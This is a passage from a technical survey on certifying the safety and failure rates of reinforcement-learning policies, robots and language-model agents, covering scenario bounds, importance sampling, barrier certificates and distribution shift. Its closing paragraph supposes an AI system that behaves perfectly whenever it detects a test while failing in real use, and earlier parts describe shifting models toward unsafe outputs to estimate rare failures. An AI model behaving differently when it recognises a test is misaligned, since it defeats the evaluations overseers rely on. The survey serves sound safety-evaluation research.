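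The interval formula relies on a normal approximation, which can overstate the confidence for rare transitions. Suppose a transition occurs once in 100 trials and the permitted error rate is one in a million. The formula gives a lower limit of about 0.0001. But a transition with a slightly smaller probability would occur at least once in 100 trials about 1% of the time, which is far more often than the permitted error rate. If the policy needs that transition to succeed, a lower limit that is too high makes the guarantee too optimistic. The exact binomial intervals that Ryan and Stengel used would avoid this problem.

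The next step extends the guarantee from the 300 environments to an unseen one. If all 300 performances were known exactly, the lowest would solve a scenario program with one variable, and the scenario theorem would bound the risk that performance in a new environment falls below it. Only lower bounds are known, however, and each can be wrong. All 300 are valid with probability $0.9999^{300}$, or 97.0%, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. At most one is wrong with probability 99.96%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few wrong bounds and treat them like discarded scenarios, which raises the risk bound slightly but preserves the confidence.

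The table below gives results for four benchmarks, with up to a million runs in each environment. The first column is the policy's true performance, which the method is not given, in the worst verification environment. The last column is the share of 1,000 new environments in which the policy did worse than the certified level.

| Benchmark | True worst | Certified level | Risk bound | Observed risk |
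|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, probability of reaching its target without a crash | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Exploration vehicle, probability of reaching its goal | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game, expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Chain, expected steps (fewer is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The certified levels are close to the true ones, but verification alone took 300 million runs, a million in each of 300 environments. The observed risks are about what one would expect from the average bound of Calafiore and Campi, by which a new environment falls below the worst of 300 with probability 1/301, or 0.33%. Most of the difference between 0.33% and 2.7% comes from requiring 99% confidence.

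A designer can certify a higher level by discarding the worst environments. For the drone, discarding five raises the risk bound to 5.2% and the observed risk to 2.3%. Discarding ten raises them to 7.5% and 5.7%.

A certificate can be correct even when the policy is poor. A second training method produced a policy for the exploration vehicle that reached the goal with a probability of only 0.0002 in the worst environment, and the certificate correctly guaranteed that probability.

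### Test runs without a model

Interval MDPs need finitely many states, and the confidence has to cover every uncertain transition. The drone's model has 86,912 transitions. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) bound performance directly from test runs, without a model. Each task is an entire MDP, and tasks may differ in their dynamics, rewards, goals and starting states.

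The designer draws $n$ tasks independently from an unknown distribution and runs the fixed policy $m$ times in each. Let $J$ be the policy's expected performance in a task, such as its probability of success. The designer chooses a required level $B$, and the risk is the probability that $J$ is below $B$ in a new task.

For each task, the runs give a lower bound $\tilde J$ that is valid with probability at least $1-\beta$. If each run either succeeds or fails, $\tilde J$ is the lower end of an exact binomial interval. At $\beta = 10^{-4}$, a policy that succeeds in every run gets a lower bound of 91.2% after 100 runs and 99.1% after 1,000. So 100 runs per task are too few to certify any policy against a 95% requirement.

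When performance is measured as a return, here between 0 and 1000, the designer can choose among several lower bounds on the expected return. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a fixed margin from the observed average, which is 215 for 100 runs and 68 for 1,000. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the spread of the returns. For a standard deviation of 20, its margin is 242 for 100 runs and 26 for 1,000. A third method replaces the best returns with the lowest possible value before averaging. With 100 runs it replaces the best 23, so a policy that always earns 900 gets a lower bound of 693, slightly above Hoeffding's 685. In the experiments, the third method always did better than Hoeffding's inequality and was often the best with few runs, while the empirical Bernstein bound was usually the best with many.

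Test runs have to end even when the task has no end, so the method requires that the performance measured on the first part of a run never exceed the performance on the whole run. Discounted returns satisfy this if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative but have a known minimum, the designer can subtract from the measured return the largest loss that could occur after the run ends.

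Now let $k$ be the number of tasks whose lower bound falls below $B$. Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the risk is at most the ε that solves

$$\Pr\{\text{at least } K \text{ of } n-k \text{ bounds are valid}\} - \Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

The first term is a binomial probability in which each bound is valid with probability $1-\beta$. The left side is the error probability that remains after allowing for wrong bounds, and the right side is the chance of drawing at most $n-K$ bad tasks if the true risk is ε.

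The number $K$ sets how many wrong bounds the proof allows. If $K = n-k$, every bound that clears the threshold must be valid, which is too strict a requirement when there are many tasks. A smaller $K$ is easier to satisfy, but the proof counts each wrong bound it allows as a possible bad task, which raises ε. The theorem divides δ by $n+1$ so that the guarantee holds for every $K$ at once, and the designer can try them all and keep the smallest ε.

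### Two hundred tasks that all pass

Suppose the lower bounds for all 200 tasks are above the threshold, with δ = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁴. The permitted error for each $K$ is 0.01/201, or about 0.00005.

At $K = 200$, all bounds have to be valid. The chance that at least one is wrong is 2%, far more than 0.00005, so the equation has no solution. At $K = 199$, the chance that two or more are wrong is 0.0002, which is still too much. (An appendix of the paper gives a looser condition that $K = 199$ passes, but the equation itself has no solution there.) At $K = 198$, the chance that three or more are wrong is 0.0000013. This leaves an error probability of 0.0000485, and ε has to satisfy

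$$(1-\varepsilon)^{200} + 200\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{199} + 19{,}900\,\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)^{198} = 0.0000485.$$

The solution is ε = 7.15%. At $K = 197$ the bound is 8.1%, so 198 is the best choice.

If the performance on every task were known exactly, 200 tasks above a fixed threshold would give $(1-\varepsilon)^{200} = 0.01$, or ε = 2.28%. The gap has two sources.

| Calculation | Certified risk |
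|---|---|
| Performances known exactly, δ = 0.01 | 2.28% |
| Performances known exactly, δ = 0.01/201 | 4.83% |
| Theorem 5.1, allowing two wrong bounds | 7.15% |

Roughly half of the increase comes from the freedom to choose $K$ after seeing the data. The other half comes from counting two possibly wrong bounds as two bad tasks, although there is only a 2% chance that at least one of the 200 bounds is wrong.

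Most of this increase is avoidable. A task with $J < B$ can show a lower bound above $B$ only if that bound is wrong, which has probability at most β. If the risk is ε, each sampled task therefore falls below the threshold with probability at least $\varepsilon(1-\beta)$, and all 200 clear it with probability at most

$$\big(1-\varepsilon(1-\beta)\big)^{200}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives ε = 2.277%, compared with 2.276% for exactly known performances. The uncertainty within each task therefore barely changes ε, although it has already lowered the bounds $\tilde J$. If some bounds fall below $B$, the designer can compute a one-sided binomial upper confidence limit on how often this happens and divide it by $1-\beta$. The same reasoning reduces the risk bound for the 300 verification environments from 2.7% to 1.5%.

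The direct count also avoids a weak step in the published proof, which assumes that each bound that clears the threshold is valid with probability at least $1-\beta$. Selecting those bounds favours the ones that are too high, and if every task were truly below the threshold, every selected bound would be wrong. In the experiments' settings, the direct count gives a smaller risk than the theorem wherever the certificate is informative, so those published certificates still hold.

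### Bridges, cheetahs, walkers and zones

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method of 2026 in four settings, with β = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01 throughout.

In BridgeWorld, a grid world, the program has to cross one of two slippery bridges. The probability of slipping varies between tasks, from 20% to 30% on the left bridge and from 0% to 20% on the right. The researchers compared two fixed policies, one for each bridge, using 200 tasks and 1,000 runs per task. The certificates correctly showed that the right bridge is safer, although it takes longer to reach.

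Cheetah and Walker are simulated running and walking robots. Each task multiplies a robot's mass and its size by random factors between 0.37 and 2.7. The policy receives both factors as inputs, so these tests don't show whether it could handle a mass it isn't given. In Zones, a robot has to visit coloured areas in a given order while avoiding others. The instructions differ between tasks and have up to three stages.

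For these three settings the researchers used 50 tasks with 100 runs each, 100 tasks with 300 runs each, and 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. They repeated the sampling ten times and compared the averaged certificates with estimates from 10 million runs per setting. The certified probability of meeting the requirement stayed below the estimated true probability in every case and was often close to it. More tasks and more runs narrowed the gap. Computing a certificate took less than 0.02 seconds on average.

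Ten repetitions are too few to check a confidence of 99%, because even if a tenth of all certificates were wrong, all ten would be right 35% of the time. The confidence level therefore has to be justified mathematically.

The small samples also limit what the theorem can certify. Even if every task passes, its lowest risk bound is 20% with 50 tasks and 12% with 100. The direct count would give 8.8% and 4.5%.

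Each certificate also holds only for a single threshold fixed in advance. The paper plots the certified risk for many thresholds, but an engineer who uses this curve to pick a threshold needs a guarantee that covers all of them together.

On BridgeWorld, the new method gave tighter bounds than interval MDPs did from the same tasks and runs. On a larger grid, the new bounds changed little, but the interval bounds became much weaker because the confidence had to cover more transitions. Interval MDPs are still useful for finite systems whose performance can get worse after the observed part of a run, because they use a model to bound performance over the whole future.

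### The next task and the next episode

These certificates concern a policy's average performance in a new task, not the result of its next run. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 95% of runs in every warehouse. If the requirement is a success rate of at least 90%, every warehouse meets it, so the risk of missing the requirement is zero even though one run in 20 fails. If the robot instead always succeeded in 95% of warehouses and always failed in the other 5%, its next run in a new warehouse would still have a 5% chance of failing, but the risk of missing the requirement would also be 5%.

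Schnitzer and colleagues recommend guarantees for the next task when a policy will run many times in the same place and occasional failures are easy to fix. For a single medical decision, a guarantee for the next episode matters more. PAC-Bayes control also bounds the expected result of the next episode if each sampled environment includes all the randomness in a run.

A guarantee for the next task implies a weaker one for the next episode. If at least 92.85% of tasks have a success rate of 99% or more, a run in a new task succeeds with probability at least 0.9285 × 0.99, or 91.9%. Testing for the next episode directly takes far fewer runs. If a policy is run once in each of 200 tasks and succeeds every time, its failure probability in a new episode is at most 2.28% with 99% confidence. The certificate for the next task would need 200,000 runs at the largest setting in the experiments.

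Runs within one task share its mass, friction or wind, so the 200,000 runs are not independent episodes. The paper concludes that a guarantee for the next episode can use only one run per task. This is too strict, because the designer can average the runs within each task and treat the 200 averages as independent measurements, each with an expected value equal to the next episode's success rate. Averaging can help when results vary a lot within tasks and little between them, but if they vary mostly between tasks, only testing on more tasks helps.

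In both cases, the next task must come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This condition fails when, for example, the tests run in a simulator and the policy then controls a real robot.

### Certificates over states

A barrier function marks a region of states from which the policy should remain safe. The methods described so far give a single number for the policy, so they don't show which states are unsafe.

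Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, learn such regions from sampled trajectories. They label each trajectory as safe or unsafe, and the labels can also reflect requirements on a whole run, such as a limit on average speed. The policy sees images, so a neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space, they fit two linear barrier functions, one marking a cautious safe region and the other a less cautious one. The safety of states between the two boundaries is uncertain, and a second phase of training starts the policy from situations that tend to lead there.

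The experiments used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and a cart that balances a pole, with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.001. After the second phase, the reported bounds on the probability of a violation narrowed from 0.11 to 0.41 down to 0.09 to 0.18 for Ant, and from 0.21 to 0.48 down to 0.10 to 0.15 for the cart. Continuing with ordinary training left much wider ranges, 0.20 to 0.45 for Ant and 0.21 to 0.43 for the cart. The closest competing method, which trains on adversarial situations of increasing difficulty, reached 0.09 to 0.24 for Ant and 0.10 to 0.19 for the cart.

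The stated confidence is doubtful, however, and the bounds are better treated as estimates. The short formula that Prashant and Easwaran use for the bounds doesn't follow from the scenario theorem they cite. With two adjustable parameters and no violations in 1,000 trajectories, the formula gives a violation probability of at most 0.47%, while the theorem gives about 0.92%. The formula also omits the factor that accounts for choosing which scenarios to discard. They also fit the barriers by gradient steps, whereas the theorem covers only the exact optimum of a convex program.

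An engineer who wants only the failure probability could count unsafe runs. With 1,000 fresh runs, a 99.9% binomial interval is at most about 0.11 wide, much narrower than the reported gap of 0.30 for Ant before the second phase. The barrier functions are more useful for finding situations that need further training.

If the system's equations are known, a certificate can guarantee the probability of success without any test runs. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train a neural network $V$ for systems with continuous random disturbances. The system has to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe region. The network must meet four conditions:

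- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 at every possible starting state.
- $V$ is at least $L$ in the unsafe region.
- At every state outside the goal and the unsafe region, $V$ decreases on average.

A quantity that decreases on average and is never negative is unlikely to grow much. The chance that $V$ ever climbs from 1 or less to $L$ is at most $1/L$, by the reasoning behind Markov's inequality. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1-1/L$. A 99% guarantee requires $L = 100$.

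It is difficult to ensure that the conditions hold at every state. In the first of two methods, Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute bounds on $V$ and its average change over each cell. The training loss is the sum of the worst possible violations, so the conditions hold everywhere once it reaches zero. The same method can also train a controller together with its certificate. But as with any grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In their benchmarks, the method worked for systems with up to five variables.

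The second method samples states and imposes the conditions only at those states. If all layers of the network except the last are fixed, $V$ is a weighted sum of known functions, and each condition is linear in the weights. Training the last layer is then a linear program, to which the scenario theorem applies. With 100 weights, the simple rule of Campi and colleagues requires about 228,000 states at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Checking this many states is feasible because each check uses only the equations, not a simulated run. The method worked for systems with at least ten variables.

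The sampled version only guarantees, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set of states that has probability at most ε under the sampling distribution. This ε is a share of states and doesn't directly measure how many runs fail. As with uncertain parameters, a region can span a wide range of every variable and still have a tiny probability. Every run may pass through such a region, for example if it is a doorway. The argument for $1-1/L$ requires the average decrease at every state along the way, so even a tiny exceptional set can invalidate it. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to check the exceptional set or show that runs don't enter it.

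*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses certificate functions only to score policies. It covers sequences of similar tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle when the start and the goal both move one unit to the left in each new task. The method trains a function on successful demonstrations from a few tasks. The function must be non-negative at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, decrease along each demonstration until the goal, and decrease from one task to the next.

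They then run other policies on unseen tasks and count the states at which these conditions fail. In their experiments, policies with fewer violations solved more tasks. The violations also show where a policy goes wrong, which a success rate does not.

Their theorem guarantees that every demonstration reaches its goal safely if the function meets all the conditions. It doesn't cover the policies under test, and the violation count comes with neither an ε nor a δ. A policy that takes a different but safe route to the goal may also violate the conditions, because the function's measure of progress was learned from the demonstrations.

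## Rare failures and changed conditions, 2016 to 2026

In the cruise control example, ninety test passes were enough to certify a violation probability of at most 5% with 99% confidence. For rarer failures, the same formula bounds the violation probability at about $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, with confidence $1-\delta$, after $N$ independent runs without a failure.

At 99% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 6.6 million. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists failure rates at which various machines might be ready for large-scale use. For a robot that handles goods, the limit is 10⁻⁴ per item, which would take 46,000 test items to certify. For aircraft, it is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which would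 take 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years for a single aircraft.

### Making failures common in tests

Importance sampling saves runs by testing mostly in dangerous conditions and correcting for this afterwards. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails in case $x$, and let $p_{\text{use}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ be the densities of cases in use and in the tests. The failure probability in use is then

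$$V_{\text{use}} = \int f(x)\,p_{\text{use}}(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,w(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

The engineer therefore counts each failure with the weight $w(x)$ and divides the total by the number of tests.

Suppose that one trip in 10,000 is on ice, and that a car crashes on 1% of icy trips and on no others. Its failure probability is one in a million per trip, so an engineer would need 100 million ordinary trips to see about 100 crashes. If half the test trips are on ice, 20,000 trips are enough. Icy trips are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the engineer counts each crash as 0.0002 of a crash. With that weight, 100 crashes in 20,000 trips give the correct estimate of one in a million.

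Suppose the car also crashes on 1% of foggy trips, fog is as rare as ice, and the engineer doesn't know that fog is a danger. The true failure probability is then two in a million. There is a 99% chance that the 20,000 tests include no crash in fog, in which case the engineer reports about half the true value. If the tests do include one, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the true value, because the rare large overestimates offset the frequent underestimates.

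A certificate requires more than an accurate estimate. In this example, 10,000 of the tests take place in ordinary conditions. If none ends in a crash, they show with 99% confidence only that the risk away from ice is at most 0.046%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee, but any such guarantee must account for heavily weighted failures that the tests may have missed.

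### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) applied importance sampling to two trained agents. One had to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall, and the other had to control a simulated humanoid without letting it fall. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to show which starting positions were dangerous.

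The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from a given start, using failures already recorded during the training of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. To find a failure, they drew many random starts and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starts with probability proportional to the square root of the predicted risk and reweighted the results. With a perfect predictor, the square root gives the most precise estimate, because a run from a risky start may still succeed.

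| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two are the numbers needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Guided testing found a humanoid failure about 3,100 times faster than random testing, but estimated the failure rate only 34 times faster. The speedup is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. The method relies on the final agent failing in similar situations to its predecessors.

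Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives an example of poor coverage in which a simulated pendulum can fall to the left or right. An older method, which draws disturbances from the same distribution whatever the pendulum is doing, learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low but varied by only about five percentage points over ten trials, so agreement between repeated estimates is weak evidence that they are right.

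Their own method chooses disturbances based on the current state, and it found both directions. On four simulated systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, its average error was 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for random sampling with the same number of simulations (50,000). The smallest error is hard to interpret because the reference value for the pendulum came from about 200 failures in 10 million runs and is itself uncertain by about 7%.

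Language models suit importance sampling because a computer can calculate the exact probability of any output, and therefore its weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that alters a model's parameters so that it produces a chosen rare event more often, and then reweights the outputs. The researchers tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they knew independently, some as rare as one in a billion. The easiest setting to verify was whether particular tokens (words or pieces of words) appear. In that setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million.

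The estimates are still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, so an event estimated at one in 100 million might be as likely as one in 6 million. Both models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method takes many samples.

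Engineers can also use a failure search to improve the policy. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, collect extra training data in scenarios that a learned model ranks as risky. They report 59% to 67% fewer failures in walking and manipulation tasks, and 8% to 25% fewer for policies that follow written instructions. The model's scores only rank scenarios, so they are not estimates of how often the remaining failures will occur.

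### Proving part of the set safe

When the equations of a system are known, an engineer can prove that whole regions of cases are safe instead of sampling them. Probabilistic µ-analysis, which researchers began to study in the 1990s, does this for linear systems using the structured singular value µ. The algorithm starts with the whole box of uncertain parameters. Bounds on µ may show that every system in the box is stable, or that every system is unstable. If they show neither, the algorithm cuts the box in two and examines each part. At the end it adds up the probabilities of the boxes:

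$$\Pr\{\text{proved unstable}\} \;\le\; \Pr\{\text{unstable}\} \;\le\; \Pr\{\text{proved unstable}\} + \Pr\{\text{undecided}\}.$$

For example, at a gain of 2350 the cruise control is unstable for cars lighter than 1200 kg. After four cuts of the range from 1000 to 3000 kg, the algorithm has proved instability up to 1125 kg and stability from 1250 kg. If the masses are uniformly distributed, the probability of instability is therefore between 6.25% and 12.5%, and the true value is 10%. Each further cut halves the undecided part. These bounds have no confidence parameter δ because the algorithm draws no random samples.

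In their 2022 conference paper *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*, Roos, Biannic and Evain tested the method on a satellite with flexible solar panels, moving fuel and 17 uncertain parameters. The requirement was on the H-infinity norm from disturbances to pointing error, which was 0.0101 for the nominal satellite. Among 100,000 random variations of the satellite, the highest norm was 0.0111. A worst-case search with µ then took nine seconds to find a variation with a norm of 0.0289, at a frequency where the random samples had shown no problem.

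A designer who knows only the worst case might reject the controller. For uniformly distributed parameters, probabilistic µ-analysis showed in about 100 seconds that the norm exceeds its nominal value around that frequency with probability at most 0.001%. With a normal distribution concentrated near the nominal values, the bound fell to about one in 80 billion, so the designer still needs to know the distribution.

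The method depends on a linear model and gets slow when many parameters strongly affect the result. For more complex machines, He, Fan and colleagues suggest proving safety where possible and testing random samples of the rest. If a proof covers 99% of cases, the remaining 1% can fail at a rate of one in 10,000 without pushing the total failure rate above one in a million. Checking this takes about 46,000 runs instead of 4.6 million, but all must come from the unproved cases.

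### When the cases in use differ from the tests

Importance sampling corrects for a known difference between tests and use. Usually the designer knows at most a limit on the difference. One such limit is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Failure is one such event, so

$$V_{\text{use}} = V_{\text{test}} + (V_{\text{use}} - V_{\text{test}}) \le \varepsilon + \mathrm{TV}.$$

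If 90% of trips follow the test distribution and the other 10% could follow any distribution, the distance is at most 0.1, and the certified bound rises from ε = 0.01 to 0.11.

Another limit is a number $c$ such that no case is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the tests. The weight $w(x)$ is then at most $c$ everywhere, and

$$V_{\text{use}} = \int f(x)\,w(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx \le c\int f(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx \le c\,\varepsilon.$$

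With ε = 0.01 and $c = 5$, the bound is 0.05. The same limit applies to an opponent in the CVaR formula with α = 1/5.

For rare failures, only the second bound is much use. If ε is one in a million, a factor of 5 still leaves five in a million, while a total variation distance of 0.1 makes the first bound 10%. But $c$ is infinite if use includes any case that the tests exclude, such as the unmodelled cases that Chen, Aravena and Zhou warned about. A designer can combine the two ideas by applying $c$ to most cases and adding the probability of the rest:

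$$V_{\text{use}} \le c\,\varepsilon + \Pr_{\text{use}}\{w(x) > c\}.$$

If 0.1% of trips take place in untested conditions, the total can't be certified below 0.1%, however many tests the policy passes.

*MMLA* (2026), a paper on a learning architecture, extends the total variation bound to comparisons between two policies. The gap between their failure rates can change by up to twice the total variation distance between test conditions and conditions of use. At a distance of 0.05, that is ten percentage points, so a policy that failed eight points less often in tests may fail more often in use. Running more of the same tests doesn't remove this error.

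For a single parameter, a designer may be able to determine $c$ from records. If tests draw car masses uniformly between 1000 and 3000 kg, each 100 kg band contains 5% of the tests. If sales data show that the real distribution is nowhere denser than 25% of the fleet per 100 kg, $c$ is 5. But with ten independent parameters, each with a ratio of up to 5, $c$ can reach $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million.

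He, Fan and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio from data. Estimating it is hardest for the rare cases that matter most. Suppose dangerous cases make up one in a million tests but one in 10,000 real trips, so that $c$ is at least 100. An engineer who records 1,000 real trips has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

Comparing only the costs of simulated and real runs is easier. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) measures the shift by the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which limits how much more often the real cost exceeds any given level than the simulated cost does. Estimating this distance from 1,000 real runs leaves an uncertainty of about 4.8 percentage points at 99% confidence, even if the simulated distribution is known exactly. If none of those runs failed, counting failures alone would certify a failure rate of at most 0.46%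 at the same confidence, so the simulator adds little here for rare failures.

Other researchers measure how far cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) assumes that no disturbance moves more than a known distance β. The failure rate in use is then at most the probability that a test case lies within β of a failing one. At a gain of 2950, the cruise control is unstable for cars lighter than 1500 kg. If real cars may be up to 100 kg lighter than the tested ones, the engineer should count every test car under 1600 kg as a failure, which raises the violation probability from 25% to 30%. Unlike $c$, β allows new cases, provided they are close to tested ones. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses a related distance to extend PAC-Bayes certificates from simulation to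 real environments. Both guarantees can fail if the real shift exceeds the assumed distance.

A robot experiment in *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) shows how quickly a guarantee can fail when noise exceeds the calibrated range. The method was meant to keep violations to 5%. The median violation rate was between 2.7% and 4.4% under the calibration conditions and three changed ones. Above the calibrated noise range, it rose to 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating for more noise than the robot is likely to meet.

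### Reused tests, shared faults and reactions

An engineer who tests $M$ policies on the same $N$ runs and picks one that passed every run must replace δ with δ/M, as with a finite list of controllers. The upper bound on that policy's failure probability becomes $\ln(M/\delta)/N$. With 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.046% for one policy and 0.085% for 50.

This correction assumes that the engineers fixed the list of policies before testing. In practice, engineers often change a policy after a failed test and rerun the same tests. The correction still works if they learn only whether each policy passed all its runs and stop at the first pass, because the second policy is then whatever they would build after one failure, the third whatever they would build after two, and so on. Twenty rounds therefore involve at most 20 policies, and the bound is 0.076%. But if the engineers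 study the failed runs and train the policy to handle them, the results could lead to any number of different policies, so the next one needs fresh tests.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar correction during training. The method estimates the policy's safety from new runs at every update. If each estimate has probability at most $\delta$ of being wrong, the confidence that all the estimates are correct over $K$ updates falls to $1-K\delta$. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ can be at most one in 100,000.

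Copies of one policy also share its faults. Suppose that 10,000 delivery robots run the same network and that each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, for an average of one failure a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all have the same cause, such as a software fault that appears on certain dates, there is a 0.01% chance each day that all 10,000 robots fail together. A certificate for a single robot doesn't show which case applies. Shared faults also make a second copy of a policy a poor backup. Two independent controllers with this failure rate fail together on one day in 100 million, but two identical ones with the same inputs fail together on one day in 10,000.

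Dependence between test runs also weakens the evidence. If $n$ results have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$ times the variance of one result. With 10,000 runs and a correlation of 0.01, the average is only as precise as one from 99 independent runs.

Finally, the environment may react to the policy. Drivers may cut in front of an automated car more often once they learn that it always brakes, and tests with recorded traffic can't show this. He, Fan and colleagues propose treating such people as opponents who may do anything within limits set by law and domain knowledge. Even without such reactions, a new policy leads the system into different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a safety threshold calibrated under one policy is therefore not directly valid for the next. It assumes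 a limit on how much a policy change can worsen the safety score of any run, and adds a corresponding margin to the threshold.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have so far mostly estimated language models' failure rates rather than certified them. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study models whose safety training has made failures rare. They make failures more common by shifting the model along a direction derived from that training, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the unshifted model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. The extrapolation could miss failures that the shift doesn't make more common. An agent's risk in use also depends on what people ask of it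 and how websites and other programs respond, and no one has a convincing value of $c$ for these.

In the 2024 "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal, David Dalrymple and co-authors suggest checking an AI system against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. They accept a bound on the probability of harm where a full proof isn't feasible. The bound applies to the real world only if the model describes it accurately. He, Fan and colleagues object to methods that rely on explicit models of complex environments, because such models either omit rare cases or become too conservative to be useful. Their own sampling approach fails in a different way if the system can recognise a test. A system that fails in 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test would pass all 4.6 million runs and be certified with a failure probability of at most one in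 a million. Cases that the system can recognise as real use have probability zero in the tests, so $c$ is infinite and more tests of the same kind cannot reveal these failures.
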